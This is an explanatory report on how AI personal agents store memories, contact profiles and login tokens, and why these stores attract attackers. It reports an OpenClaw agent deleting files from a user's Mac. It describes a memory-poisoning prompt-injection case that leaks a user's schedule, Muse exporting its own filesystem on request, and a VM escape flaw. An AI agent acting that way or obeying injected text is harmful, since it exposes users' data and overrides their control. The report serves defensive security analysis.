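# Accumulated personal memory in AI assistants as a target for attackers

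## What a personal agent keeps between sessions

A personal agent is an AI assistant that acts for one person across that person's accounts, often unattended. Besides suggesting flights, as a chatbot can, it can check the calendar for free dates, book the flight, pay for it and write to the hotel about a late arrival. Meta launched a personal agent for consumers, Muse, on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI launched its own, Dots, three weeks later. Muse needs connections to email, calendar, financial, health and smart-home apps, and SiliconANGLE pointed out at the launch that this gives it access to a far wider range of information about a person than Facebook or Instagram has.

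The agent builds up a memory store, everything it keeps between sessions: notes, summaries, transcripts, logs and search indexes. It can also use saved credentials, which are the passwords, keys, cookies and tokens that open an account without the user having to log in again. A service issues a token after a user logs in and then accepts it in place of the password, so anyone with a copy can usually use it. Someone who copies both the memory store and the credentials gets a description of the user's life and the means to log in to many of their accounts.

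### Why the agent needs stored text

The language model in an agent does not change with use, because its parameters are fixed after training. It computes each reply from the text in its input, and that text is lost when the session ends unless another program saves it. To provide memory, the software around the model writes text to disk during one session and inserts a selection of it into the model's input during a later one.

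Agents still need separate memory even though models can now take in very long inputs. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) improves recall within a session, but nothing in the window automatically carries over to the next. The products discussed below keep memory as text, but the survey also describes research systems that keep it as numbers inside the model's working state, where an auditor cannot simply open a file and read it.

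Microsoft, which sells a memory-equipped assistant called Copilot, says saved text makes an agent more useful by letting it adapt to its user's preferences and build up knowledge that helps with later work. Microsoft also says the same text shapes what the agent does next and which tools it calls, so someone who can alter the memory can alter the agent's behaviour.

### One appointment, from chat to calendar

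Suppose that on Monday a user mentions in chat a hospital scan at nine on Thursday.

The first step is capture, which means deciding that the remark is worth keeping. Lin and colleagues list several routes into memory. The user can ask the agent to remember the scan, the software can extract it when summarising the conversation, the agent can find it in the hospital's confirmation email, or another agent can pass it on. Only the first requires the user to do anything. Microsoft notes that writes to memory usually happen separately from the conversation, which makes it hard to have a person approve each one.

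Next the software shortens the remark to a brief memory entry, such as "hospital scan Thursday 9:00, keep morning free". It may later merge this entry with others, so three scans and a pharmacy order could become "has a chronic back problem", which the user never typed. Summaries can also state a claim more confidently than the user did. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which a user made a claim in one session and the researchers tested the agent in a new one. The stored notes sometimes overstated the user's confidence, and the agents relied on the claim less when the researchers edited those notes. A stolen store may therefore contain statements about someone's health that are more confident than anything the person said, and some of them may be wrong.

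The software then saves the entry in a file or database, often with an index. For search by meaning, it converts each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers built so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The original chat transcript may well stay on disk too. Lin and colleagues warn that sensitive material can accumulate indefinitely unless entries expire or the user can delete them.

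On Wednesday a colleague's email proposes a meeting at half past nine the next day. The software searches the store for relevant entries by embedding, keyword or links between people and events. It then puts the best matches, including the scan, into the model's input alongside the email.

Now the agent uses the fact and declines the meeting. This is an ordinary task for current products. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) relays a test in which the journalist Casey Newton's Dot turned down a radio appearance that clashed with the schedule. Private information can also leave the store when the agent reuses it. If the agent mentions the hospital instead of just saying "busy on Thursday morning", it tells the colleague something the user may have preferred to keep quiet.

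Lin and colleagues divide the cycle slightly differently, into six phases: write, store, retrieve, execute, share and propagate, and forget and roll back. The last two matter because information gets copied as the agent uses it. By Thursday the scan may appear in the chat transcript, the memory entry, the index, the log of Wednesday's task and the sent email. A user can tell Muse to "forget" specific things, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, but removing the memory entry does not necessarily remove the other copies.

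### Where the notes, logs and keys sit

OpenClaw, a free agent that people install themselves, stores its memory on the user's own machine. Its notes are plain-text Markdown files. Transcripts of past sessions are kept nearby in log files, and account keys are in configuration files under the same user account. The owner can read, correct or delete all of this without asking a company, and so can any program that runs with the owner's permissions. The notes don't always stay on the machine, because many users pair OpenClaw with a model on a company's servers, and each request then sends some of the notes to those servers.

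Chatbots with memory store it on the provider's servers instead. ChatGPT keeps a list of saved entries with the user's account. Claude keeps a summary of past chats, which Anthropic's software updates daily, and can also search the chats themselves. Users can view the saved entries or summary on a settings page and the transcripts in their chat history. When a user connects a mailbox or calendar, the provider generally also holds the access token.

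Microsoft treats its own assistant's memories like other mailbox data. They fall under Customer Lockbox, which requires Microsoft's engineers to ask the customer before opening the customer's data. They are also encrypted at rest, which means they are scrambled in storage so that only someone with the right key can read them. This protection lasts until an authorised program unlocks the data, which happens whenever the assistant needs to look something up.

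Muse uses a third arrangement, in which each user has a separate virtual machine in the cloud. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others while software keeps them apart. According to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), Meta stores the user's data and the credentials for every connected service on this machine. A "limited" amount of data leaves it for other Meta systems, for telemetry and for running the model. By default, Meta may use the queries that reach its models, though users can switch this off, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*.

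In *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem*, James (2026) describes asking Muse, two weeks after its launch, to archive every file it could see and send the archive to a Google Drive account. Muse complied, and the archive unpacked to 6.8 gigabytes. Most of the files James describes are system software and documentation, but the archive also held Muse's memory. This was again in plain Markdown, with a short sheet of facts, preferences and commitments, and dated files for day-to-day notes. A folder of logs contained 113 records of subagents, the helper processes that handle parts of a task. Several file names match OpenClaw's, so in this respect the cloud product looks much like the home-installed one moved to a rented computer.

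The archive also contained SSH key files (SSH is a common way to log in to another computer), but James could not establish whether the keys were active or what they opened. The files do not necessarily contradict Sheasha, who writes that the user's real credentials are never exposed to the part of the system where the agent works, because a service outside it handles them. These two accounts suggest that the agent can reach Muse's notes and logs, while an internal barrier on the same machine protects the user's keys. James's account covers one user's machine in September, and Meta may have changed the layout since.

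According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, each dot has a dedicated cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and learns its user's preferences and ways of thinking as they work together.

### How many people have one

The best figure for Muse comes from Meta's (2026) earnings call of 21 October, where the company reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up an agent in a month and a half. About a quarter of them, or roughly 2.5 million, used it on any given day. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) cites a similar outside estimate, from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, for the first 40 days. Around the start of October, more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops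 3 Million Weekly Users*.

For security, the number of people who have set up an agent matters more than daily use, which is the better measure of whether a product is catching on. Sensor Tower put Muse's seven-day retention in the US at 30%, so many people seem to have tried it, connected an account or two and stopped using it. Their notes and logins presumably remain stored until someone deletes them.

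The services people connect to an agent also affect what it keeps. Meta said on the call that shopping is the most common use of Muse, with more than a quarter of users doing it and an average purchase above $200. Email, calendar and other productivity services come next.

No comparable figure for Dots seems to be public. OpenAI at first offered them only to paying ChatGPT customers, and on 2 December it extended them to the $20-a-month Plus tier (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). Both companies want a much larger audience. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse to serve billions of people, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has told reporters to expect a mass-market product on that scale "someday".

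### Who might come for it

Hed Kovetz, a security specialist interviewed in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (2026), would like the help but does not trust Muse or Dots with email, bank details or health records, because somebody could take advantage of the agent or the agent could go beyond its instructions on its own. An agent can do the latter without an attacker. Axios mentions an OpenClaw agent that deleted files from the Mac of Summer Yue, a Meta employee who had given it access to email. Five kinds of attacker could take advantage of an agent, and they differ a good deal in what they can reach.

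- A thief with the device has the laptop or phone in hand. If it is unlocked, or the thief can unlock it, a store in local files lies open, and so does any agent app that is still logged in.

- Malware on the device works from a distance and can hit many people at once. The commonest worry here is the infostealer, a program that copies valuable files and saved logins and sends them to a criminal. Moving the store to the cloud does not remove this attacker. In September the researcher Patrick Wardle showed that malware already running on a Mac could change a hidden setting in the Muse app, redirect its dictation traffic and capture the token that controls the agent. Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, describes a demonstration in which the hijacked session gave away the location of a linked iPhone. Meta fixed the app within a day.

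- An outsider who controls text that the agent reads never has to touch the device or the server. The method is prompt injection: text in a web page, email or tool result that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. Memory lets such an attack wait. In a hypothetical case that Microsoft bases on patterns from real research, a shared document contains hidden instructions and nothing happens when the assistant processes it. Days later an unrelated conversation sets them off, the assistant writes the attacker's content into its memory, and from then on the attacker receives every update to the user's schedule.

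- Another customer of the same service starts with a legitimate account and tries to get out of it. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported on a flaw that could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal Meta databases. Meta closed it before the public arrived. That flaw concerned the company's own data, but the privacy of each user's cloud computer rests on the same kind of wall.

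- An insider or intruder at the provider is an employee who abuses access, or a hacker who has broken into the company's systems. This attacker may be able to reach many users' stores at once, and a user can do little about it beyond handing over less. Meta has announced a version of Muse with this threat in mind, the Confidential VM, which would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds. On the October call Zuckerberg was still describing it as coming soon.

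## What the memory and contact records contain

The best measurements of what an assistant saves come from ChatGPT users who donated their memory entries and chats to researchers. Until recently, users could download both together. Nobody seems to have published comparable measurements for Muse, so the evidence about it comes from the instructions Meta wrote for the agent.

### What 766 people's ChatGPT memories held

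*What does ChatGPT remember about you?* (Garimella) draws on the complete ChatGPT histories of about 1,200 donors. Of these donors, 766 had at least one saved memory, and together they had 12,112 distinct entries. According to *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026), the researchers recruited the donors in February 2026 from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks. The donors gave consent, uploaded the archive that OpenAI provides to any user on request, and filled in a short survey.

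Garimella then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to label each entry on nine attributes, including whether it held personal data, whether it concerned someone other than the user, and whether the user had stated the fact or the software had inferred it. In a second pass, the model processed each user's entries together.

About 65% of the entries contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. For example, one user likes short replies with bullet points, and another is learning Mandarin. The table shows the more sensitive kinds of entry, and one entry can count in several rows.

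| What the entry contains | Entries | Share of all 12,112 |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 1,770 | 14.6% |
| Identifying details about someone other than the user | 703 | 5.8% |
| Occupation, employer or other economic details | 700 | 5.8% |
| Location | 509 | 4.2% |
| Family details, such as marriage, children or parents | 452 | 3.7% |
| Highly sensitive matters, such as addiction, trauma or financial distress | 84 | 0.7% |
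| Medical records | 23 | 0.2% |
| Passwords and other credentials | 6 | 0.05% |

Two of the six credential entries contain actual credentials. One has a database username and password from a student's homework, and the other has a token that gives access to an account with the analytics company Mixpanel. Both users had typed the secret to get help with a task, and ChatGPT saved it. The other four entries only describe how a login works. The medical entries Garimella checked were specific, with drug names, doses and fertility treatments.

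These shares understate how often a thief would find private details, because a thief takes a person's whole store rather than one entry at random. For example, the 703 entries about other people belong to 205 users, more than a quarter of all users.

Garimella found signs that the user had explicitly requested the entry in only 0.6% of cases, so most people probably have a poor idea of what a thief would find.

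The donors are not typical of ChatGPT's users worldwide. They were paid crowd workers who knew how to export their data, and among the 1,057 with enough messages for other analyses, about three quarters were under 35 and two thirds were men. All the counts here also describe an older memory format. Zaman and Hoque (2026) note in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* that by September OpenAI had replaced the list of entries with a "Memory Summary" as the default, and that exports no longer seem to include the entries.

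### A smaller audit, with a check on the machine

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar audit of people in other countries. The researchers recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who had obtained a copy of their data using their rights under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. ChatGPT had stored memories about 65 of them, 2,050 in all. The researchers used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to label the entries according to the GDPR's definitions.

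It found personal data in 28% of entries, and 7% contained data in the law's "special categories", which cover subjects such as health, religion and sexuality. The shares are higher when counted by participant: 91% had personal data in memory, 54% had special-category data, and 35% had something about their health.

The two audits agree fairly well where they measure similar things. Most entries in both contain little or no personal data. Names appear in 14.6% of the entries Garimella studied and in roughly 11 or 12% of those Dash and colleagues studied. Both audits also found that ChatGPT saved nearly all entries without being asked. Users requested 0.6% of the saves according to Garimella, 4% according to Dash and colleagues, and 4.6% according to Zaman and Hoque, whose data appear to come from the same donors as Garimella's. The gap probably reflects the method, since both of the higher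 figures come from searching the user's preceding message for phrases like "remember this".

Two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand for personal data. They agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model 74% of the time on average. An error rate like that matters more for a rare category than for a common one, such as names. If GPT-5 had wrongly flagged one in 200 of Garimella's entries as highly sensitive, those errors would account for about 60 of the 84 entries it flagged. Garimella spot-checked some labels and warns that the results may not be fully correct.

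Definitions affect the figures even more than errors do, most clearly for health. Garimella classifies 0.2% of entries as medical records. Dash and colleagues find that about 4% of entries concern health. Zaman and Hoque report 41%, but most of that consists of details such as age, gender or occupation that a user might give when asking a medical question. Their own risk scores suggest a lower figure, because the model gave 82% of the memory records the lowest score, which was meant for records with no personal health data.

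Dash and colleagues also found psychological information in 52% of entries, but nearly three quarters of these entries record "desires", a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Many of them would probably count as mundane in Garimella's scheme. Others are more personal, such as one that describes a user's fear of failure, particularly over career decisions.

### How harmless entries identify a person

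Garimella gives an example of three entries that reveal little separately: the user is from Berlin, is a senior data engineer at the software company SAP, and has a wife called Maria who is pregnant with their second child. Someone with all three could probably identify the user in two LinkedIn searches.

Suppose, for example, that the city has four million inhabitants and the employer has 1,500 staff there, of whom 40 have that job title. If one in 40 of those has a wife called Maria, the expected number of matches is one. Each fact narrows the group left by the previous ones, so even a common first name can single out one person. This assumes that the name is as common among these engineers as in the city generally, and the attacker still needs somewhere to look up each fact. But employers and job titles are often public, and relatives' names often appear on social media. Once the attacker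 has a match, they can link every other entry in the store, including the pregnancy, to a known person.

GPT-5 assessed the 577 users in Garimella's data who had at least three memories. It rated 83% as at medium risk of re-identification and 13 people (2.3%) as at high risk. High risk meant a combination such as a name and phone number, or a name, employer, occupation and city. Nobody tried to identify the users, so these ratings are untested estimates.

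*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify people from forum posts and interviews, rather than from assistant memories. The researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, had a model condense each person's posts into a profile, and removed names, handles and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then correctly named 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. The researchers acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn pages are easier to find than most. They also tried 33 scientists from a set of interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent seems to have identified nine of them, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

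*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes a smaller case in which an agent combined clues from ChatGPT conversations, with names and email addresses masked, and correctly named a member of the researchers' own group. That group had at most 12 possible users, so the case shows that the method can work but not how often.

A thief who steals a memory store from someone's laptop or account usually already knows whose it is. Combining entries is more useful when the text leaks without the account details, or when the thief wants to identify the other people mentioned in it. A thief who knows the user's name can find out who "Maria" is with very little work.

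### Pages about other people

ChatGPT's notes about other people come from what users happen to mention. Garimella found children's names and ages, spouses' employers, colleagues' opinions of the user and the behaviour of former partners. A personal agent can collect such details systematically in a contact map, which records the people a user knows and how they are related.

TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) describes the records Muse keeps on people, based on its internal instructions, which users can open in the product's file browser. Every hour, Muse updates pages on its user and on the people who come up in the chats, messages and emails it has read. The pages cover how the user met each person, what interests they share, what they have argued about, and "tensions and alliances" within the group. Tech Times' *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in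 Your Life* (2026) reports that WIRED found something similar, including hourly updates on people's personal history and on ways to strengthen the relationship.

Muse also analyses the day's conversations each night. Its instructions direct it to infer goals that users "have not said out loud" and to note which prompts work on them. One example is "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." Such a note helps an assistant decide when to send reminders, but it could help a fraudster time fake ones just as well.

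A Meta spokesperson did not dispute TIME's findings. The company said that Muse remembers what matters to its users, including "information about others that you choose to share", so that it can be helpful, and that users decide how much access it gets and can tell it to forget things. Meta also says it does not share the data with its advertising system or with other users' agents. To improve the product, it does collect general lessons from the agents, which first remove names and other identifying details. The experiments above are a reason not to rely on such removal alone, although a lesson about the timing of reminders contains far less information about a person than a profile does.

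"Choose to share" describes a remark in a chat better than a mailbox. A single decision to connect an email account lets Muse read what hundreds of other people wrote over many years. Those people may never have used Muse. Garimella similarly points out that people whom ChatGPT users mention have not agreed to the storage, have no way of knowing about it, and so cannot ask for deletion.

Earlier technology raised a milder version of this problem. Companies can build "shadow profiles" of non-users from the address books that their friends upload. Scientific American's *Social Media Sites Can Profile Your Contacts* traces the worry about these profiles to a 2011 complaint against Facebook. An address book mainly contains names and contact details, but an assistant's contact map can also show who has fallen out with whom and whose request for money the user would probably trust.

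The instructions show what Meta wants Muse to record, but how much of this it actually records is less certain. Nobody has counted how many contacts a typical user's store covers or checked how accurate the pages are. If a user has connected only a shopping account, the store probably contains little about their contacts.

### Why a thief might prefer the summary

Garimella argues that someone who wanted a quick picture of a person's life would choose the memory file over the chats. A chat history mixes the revealing parts with code, recipes, homework and half-finished questions. The median donor in Zaman and Hoque's study had typed 427 prompts, while the users in Garimella's count had an average of 16 memory entries. Only about 4% of the conversations Zaman and Hoque examined led to a saved memory.

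The summary also saves an attacker some work because it is already roughly a profile of the user. Lermen and colleagues began their attack by condensing scattered posts into such a profile. A memory store can combine facts that the user mentioned months apart, and it may keep them even after the user deletes the chats they came from.

But the summary leaves a lot out, including passing moods. Of the psychological entries that Dash and colleagues found, 14% include emotions and 73% include desires. To estimate what else was missing, the researchers trained or prompted other models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking and tested them on about 13,600 messages. ChatGPT had saved nothing from most of these messages. The imitations produced much that was not in the real memories, and the share of entries with sensitive content rose from 28% to between 32 and 35%. That rise may be overstated because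 the researchers had first dropped messages with no sensitive content unless ChatGPT had saved a memory from them.

Memory records can also omit dates and circumstances. Zaman and Hoque give examples, with details altered for privacy, in which a question about a cough becomes a note about a persistent condition. They argue that memory makes health information riskier by turning passing symptoms into lasting traits. Their examples support this, but 3.6% of conversations and 3.6% of memory records received one of the two highest risk scores, so their totals do not show that the most dangerous material is more concentrated in memory.

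Some entries are wrong. When Dash and colleagues had a model compare memories with everything the user had typed, it rated 5% of the memories as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of these may have come from uploaded files that the model could not see. Others were guesses, such as a note that the user likes Nirvana, based on a request for similar bands. A thief who reads only the summary cannot tell which entries lack support.

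Transcripts keep the user's exact words, which an extortionist may want as proof. They also reveal things that the user never stated. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes from a single conversation. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users described their own age, gender or similar traits, and a model could still usually work out a person's country from the rest. It was much less reliable on other traits, mistaking half of the women for men and placing nobody aged 45 or over in the right age group.

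The summary therefore helps a thief mainly by saving time, and it saves less as AI makes stolen text easier to sort through. If someone deletes the memory entries but keeps the transcripts, a thief who gets the transcripts can use them to recreate the summary.

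## Saved credentials and what a thief can do with them

An agent needs at least one saved credential for every account it uses. The table lists the main kinds and their typical lifetimes, which vary by service.

| Credential | Usual lifetime | What it opens | How to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Until someone changes it | The whole account, if the thief can also pass any second login check | Change it |
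| API key (a string that identifies a program to a service) | Often until someone deletes it | Whatever the service lets that program do | Delete it in the service's settings |
| Session cookie (a small file that keeps a browser logged in) | Often weeks or longer | The website, as the logged-in user | Log out of all sessions |
| Access token | About an hour | The parts of the account that the user approved | Often only by waiting, though some services can cancel it early |
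| Refresh token | Often months, and longer if the agent keeps renewing it | A supply of new access tokens | Disconnect the agent in the account's settings |
| Device signing key (a secret number with which a device signs messages) | As long as the service accepts the matching public key | Sometimes a computer or account directly, as with SSH keys; sometimes nothing without a token | Remove the public key from the account, or end the session |

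### How an agent gets its tokens

Agents usually connect to a mailbox or calendar through OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app access to an account without giving it their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with the older practice of sharing passwords. Each app had to store the password, typically in readable form, and got far more access than it needed. The user could cut off one app only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. A break-in at any app also exposed the password.

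With OAuth, connecting an agent to a Google calendar works roughly as follows, according to Google's developer documentation:

1. The agent sends the user's browser to a Google page, along with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The user logs in on that page, with a second factor if the account has one, and decides which permissions to grant. The agent never sees the password.
3. Google returns a short code, which the agent exchanges for an access token and a refresh token.
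4. The agent attaches the access token to each request for calendar data, and the calendar service checks that the token is valid and covers the request.
5. When the access token expires, the agent sends the refresh token to Google's login server and gets a new access token.

An agent can renew its access without the user present, so it can keep answering email overnight or while its owner is on holiday. A Google refresh token lapses after six months without use, according to *Why has my Gmail account stopped or invalid?*, a help page from Nylas, a company that connects apps to mailboxes. Microsoft's refresh tokens last 90 days by default, or 24 hours for some browser-based apps. But each use of a 90-day token brings a new one, so a thief who keeps renewing can probably keep access for longer than 90 days.

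Some websites offer no OAuth connection for the user's task. An agent that operates such a site through a browser still needs a password or session cookie, which recreates the problems Hardt describes.

### Why a stolen token works without the password

Services usually check the password and second factor only at login, before they issue the cookie or token. Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* points out that cookie theft therefore bypasses two-factor authentication, and that stolen cookies keep working after the user removes the malware. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) says the malware can also wait for the user to log in to more accounts and copy those cookies. Criminals then trade the access in bundles.

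A stolen refresh token may not be enough on its own. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) notes that an app running on a server has to identify itself when it renews access, usually with its own secret. This protects against someone who finds only the token, but an intruder on the server may well find both. An app installed on the user's computer often carries its secret inside the program, and Google's documentation says a secret stored there is "obviously not treated as a secret".

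Some login servers can detect a copied refresh token. They issue a new token at every renewal and cancel the old one, so if the thief and the agent both renew, one will eventually present a cancelled token. The server can't distinguish the thief from the agent, so it cuts off both and the user has to log in again. Microsoft's platform issues new refresh tokens but does not cancel the old ones, so a stolen copy can keep working alongside the agent's.

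### Why changing the password may not lock the thief out

Many people respond to a suspected break-in by changing their password. The OAuth guidance from Lodderstedt and colleagues allows a service to cancel refresh tokens after a password change, but doesn't require it.

According to Microsoft's documentation, when users change their password, Microsoft cancels the tokens from logins that used the password. Tokens from other kinds of login survive, as do those belonging to apps that run on a server and can store a secret securely. Personal agents in the cloud would normally belong to this last group. An administrator's password reset cancels the server apps' tokens if it is done in some of Microsoft's control panels but not in another. The reliable remedy is for the user or an administrator to revoke the refresh tokens directly, which cancels every kind of token Microsoft lists.

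Whether a new Google password cancels a stolen token depends on what the token opens. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* explains that a new password cancels tokens for apps that read the user's mail, with exceptions such as scripts that run on Google's Apps Script service. Nylas' *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes aren't turning invalid* confirms that a token covering only the calendar survives. If a thief copies an agent's separate mail and calendar tokens, a new password would shut the thief out of the mailbox but leave the calendar readable, including entries such as a hospital scan on Thursday. To cut off the calendar too, the user has to disconnect the agent in the Google account's settings.

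An access token can sometimes keep working after someone decides to cancel it. Under its *Token Lifetime Policy*, the UK Ministry of Justice refuses its developers' requests for access tokens that last longer than an hour. The ministry says that if a thief stole an eight-hour token, it could not end the session until the eight hours were up.

### Why agents get broad permissions

A token's scope is the set of things it permits. A token for Google Calendar does not give access to Google Contacts. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend giving each access token the fewest permissions that will do the job, ideally for a single service and particular actions. Refresh tokens are more valuable to a thief because they cover everything the user has approved for an app. On Microsoft's platform, an app can use one refresh token to get access tokens for any service where it has permission, so a thief who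 steals that token may be able to reach the user's mail, files and calendar.

Google advises developers to ask for permissions only when the app needs them, as when a calendar app waits until the user presses "Add to Calendar". This works for an app with buttons but suits an agent poorly, because the agent's tasks are hard to predict and it may be working overnight with nobody there to approve anything. To turn down the meeting that clashed with the scan, the agent had to read the colleague's email, check the calendar and send a reply. The same permissions would let a thief read years of correspondence, write to the user's friends in the user's name and intercept password resets for other accounts.

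Users can refuse some of these permissions, but Google tells developers to switch off any feature that depends on a refused permission. Refusing therefore makes the agent less useful, and it is easier to approve the whole list on the first day. Neither Meta nor OpenAI seems to have published figures on how much access their users approve.

### Tying a token to one device

A service can make a stolen token much less useful by accepting it only from the device or program that first received it. One way to do this for OAuth tokens is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The app creates a pair of keys, one secret and one public, and the login server links the token to the public key. The app then signs each request with the secret key. A thief who has copied only the token cannot produce the signature, so the service rejects the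 thief's requests.

Google's Chrome browser does something similar for session cookies. It creates the secret key in a security chip that won't export it, and websites issue cookies that expire quickly. To get a new cookie, the browser has to prove that it still has the key. Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction in session theft" where Google has used this, but they give no figure.

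Both methods have limits. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that binding fails if the attacker gets the key as well as the token. A security chip prevents the key from being copied, but malware still running on the device may be able to make the chip sign requests. With a cloud agent, the key would probably be on the provider's machines, so binding would stop a thief who copied the tokens and left, but perhaps not one who still had access to those machines. Binding also would not help against prompt injection, because the agent itself sends the harmful request and signs it correctly.

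Deployment is furthest along in Chrome. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced in May that the feature was on by default in Chrome for Windows, for both business and personal Google accounts. Other websites have to add support themselves. There is less evidence about deployment for OAuth tokens, which matter more to most agents. Keycloak (2025), a login server that organisations can run themselves, made DPoP an officially supported feature in October 2025 after a long preview, but that doesn't show how many organisations have turned it on. Users should probably assume that a copied token will work unless the service says otherwise.

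### The theft of Drift's tokens

The clearest example of large-scale token theft from an AI product involves Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Drift's owner, Salesloft, stored tokens that connected it to customers' other systems, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. In August 2025, intruders used stolen copies of those tokens to take data from hundreds of organisations.

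The intruders had been preparing for months. Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises an investigation by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, which found that they had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where companies store program code, from March to June. They downloaded code, added a guest user and searched for secrets. They later got into the part of Amazon's cloud where Drift ran and took the customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account.

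From 8 to 18 August, the intruders used the tokens to export large amounts of data from the customers' Salesforce systems. The tokens were genuine, so the intruders did not need a flaw in Salesforce. They then searched the exported data for passwords, access keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google's threat intelligence team think the main aim was to collect more credentials (*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, 2025). On 9 August, the intruders also used tokens for Drift's email feature to open a "very small number" of Google business mailboxes.

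Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a timeline of the attack. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 12 August, explored it on and off over the next few days, and returned on 17 August to copy the text of customer support cases. The export took just over three minutes. The intruder then deleted the record of the job, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs.

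Estimates of the number of victims vary depending on what is counted. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected by the breach, according to a later report in The Hacker News (2025). Cloudflare estimates that there were "hundreds" of victims.

Cancelling the tokens took several rounds. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft asked customers to reconnect, but its notice did not mention the token theft, as Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out. Salesloft also said that customers who did not use the Salesforce connection were unaffected. On 28 August Google's analysts reported that the theft extended beyond that connection, and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to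 Drift as compromised.

Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September. It replaced the keys Drift used to identify itself to other services, which cancelled all the affected OAuth tokens at once. It could not cancel API keys this way, so customers who had connected Drift with them had to revoke each key at the connected service.

A personal agent's provider may similarly hold many people's tokens in one place. It could also cancel many of them centrally, which is better than relying on each user to do it. But better checks might have stopped the Drift intruders earlier. Salesloft said that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of internet addresses, while the intruders connected from others, including some on the anonymity network Tor. If Salesforce customers had restricted the connection to Drift's own addresses, the tokens alone would probably not have been enough to get in.

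### What revoking a credential cannot undo

Cloudflare searched the stolen support cases and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers had pasted in while asking for help. It replaced them all, so the stolen copies no longer worked, and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. On 9 August, the intruder had also tried a Cloudflare token from an unknown source, but it was invalid.

Cloudflare could not do anything similar about the email addresses, phone numbers and correspondence in the same files, and it suspects that the intruder will use the material for targeted attacks on customers. The export had finished three days before Salesloft revoked the first tokens. It took three minutes, well within the hour an access token typically lasts, so short lifetimes do little against a thief who is ready to copy everything at once. Revoking a token also does not undo an email or a payment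 that the thief has already sent.

After a break-in, a user can disconnect a personal agent from every account and change every password, perhaps in an evening, but can't change a diagnosis, a child's name or the history of a family quarrel. Some personal facts go out of date quickly, such as the time of a medical scan, but the reason for the scan may stay sensitive for life. The people in the agent's contact map also have no way to undo what the thief has learned about them.

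## How gathering data in one place changes the damage

When a user connects ten accounts to an agent, a thief can still break into each one separately, but the agent's store adds a way into all of them at once. Whether that leaves the user worse off depends on how likely a breach of the store is, how much damage it would do, and how much safer the agent makes the accounts themselves.

### A model with invented numbers

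Suppose each account has a chance p of being breached in a given year, and a breach would cost the user an amount v. The store adds a route with its own yearly chance, q, and its own loss, L. Then:

expected yearly loss = (sum of p × v over all accounts) + q × L

L is the breach impact, the total harm that one successful break-in causes to the user and to others. It equals the sum of all the v's plus any harm that only the combined data makes possible.

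All the figures in this example are invented. A user has ten accounts worth $2,000 each, and each has a 1% chance of a breach per year, so the expected loss is $200 a year. The user then gets an agent whose memory store also has a 1% chance of a breach per year. A breach of the store would expose all ten accounts and cause another $5,000 of combined harm, so the loss from that breach, L, is $25,000, and the store adds $250 a year to the expected loss.

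The chance of losing everything at once changes much more. With the agent, the chance of losing all ten accounts in one year is 1%. Without it, the chance is negligible if breaches are independent, because it is 1% to the tenth power.

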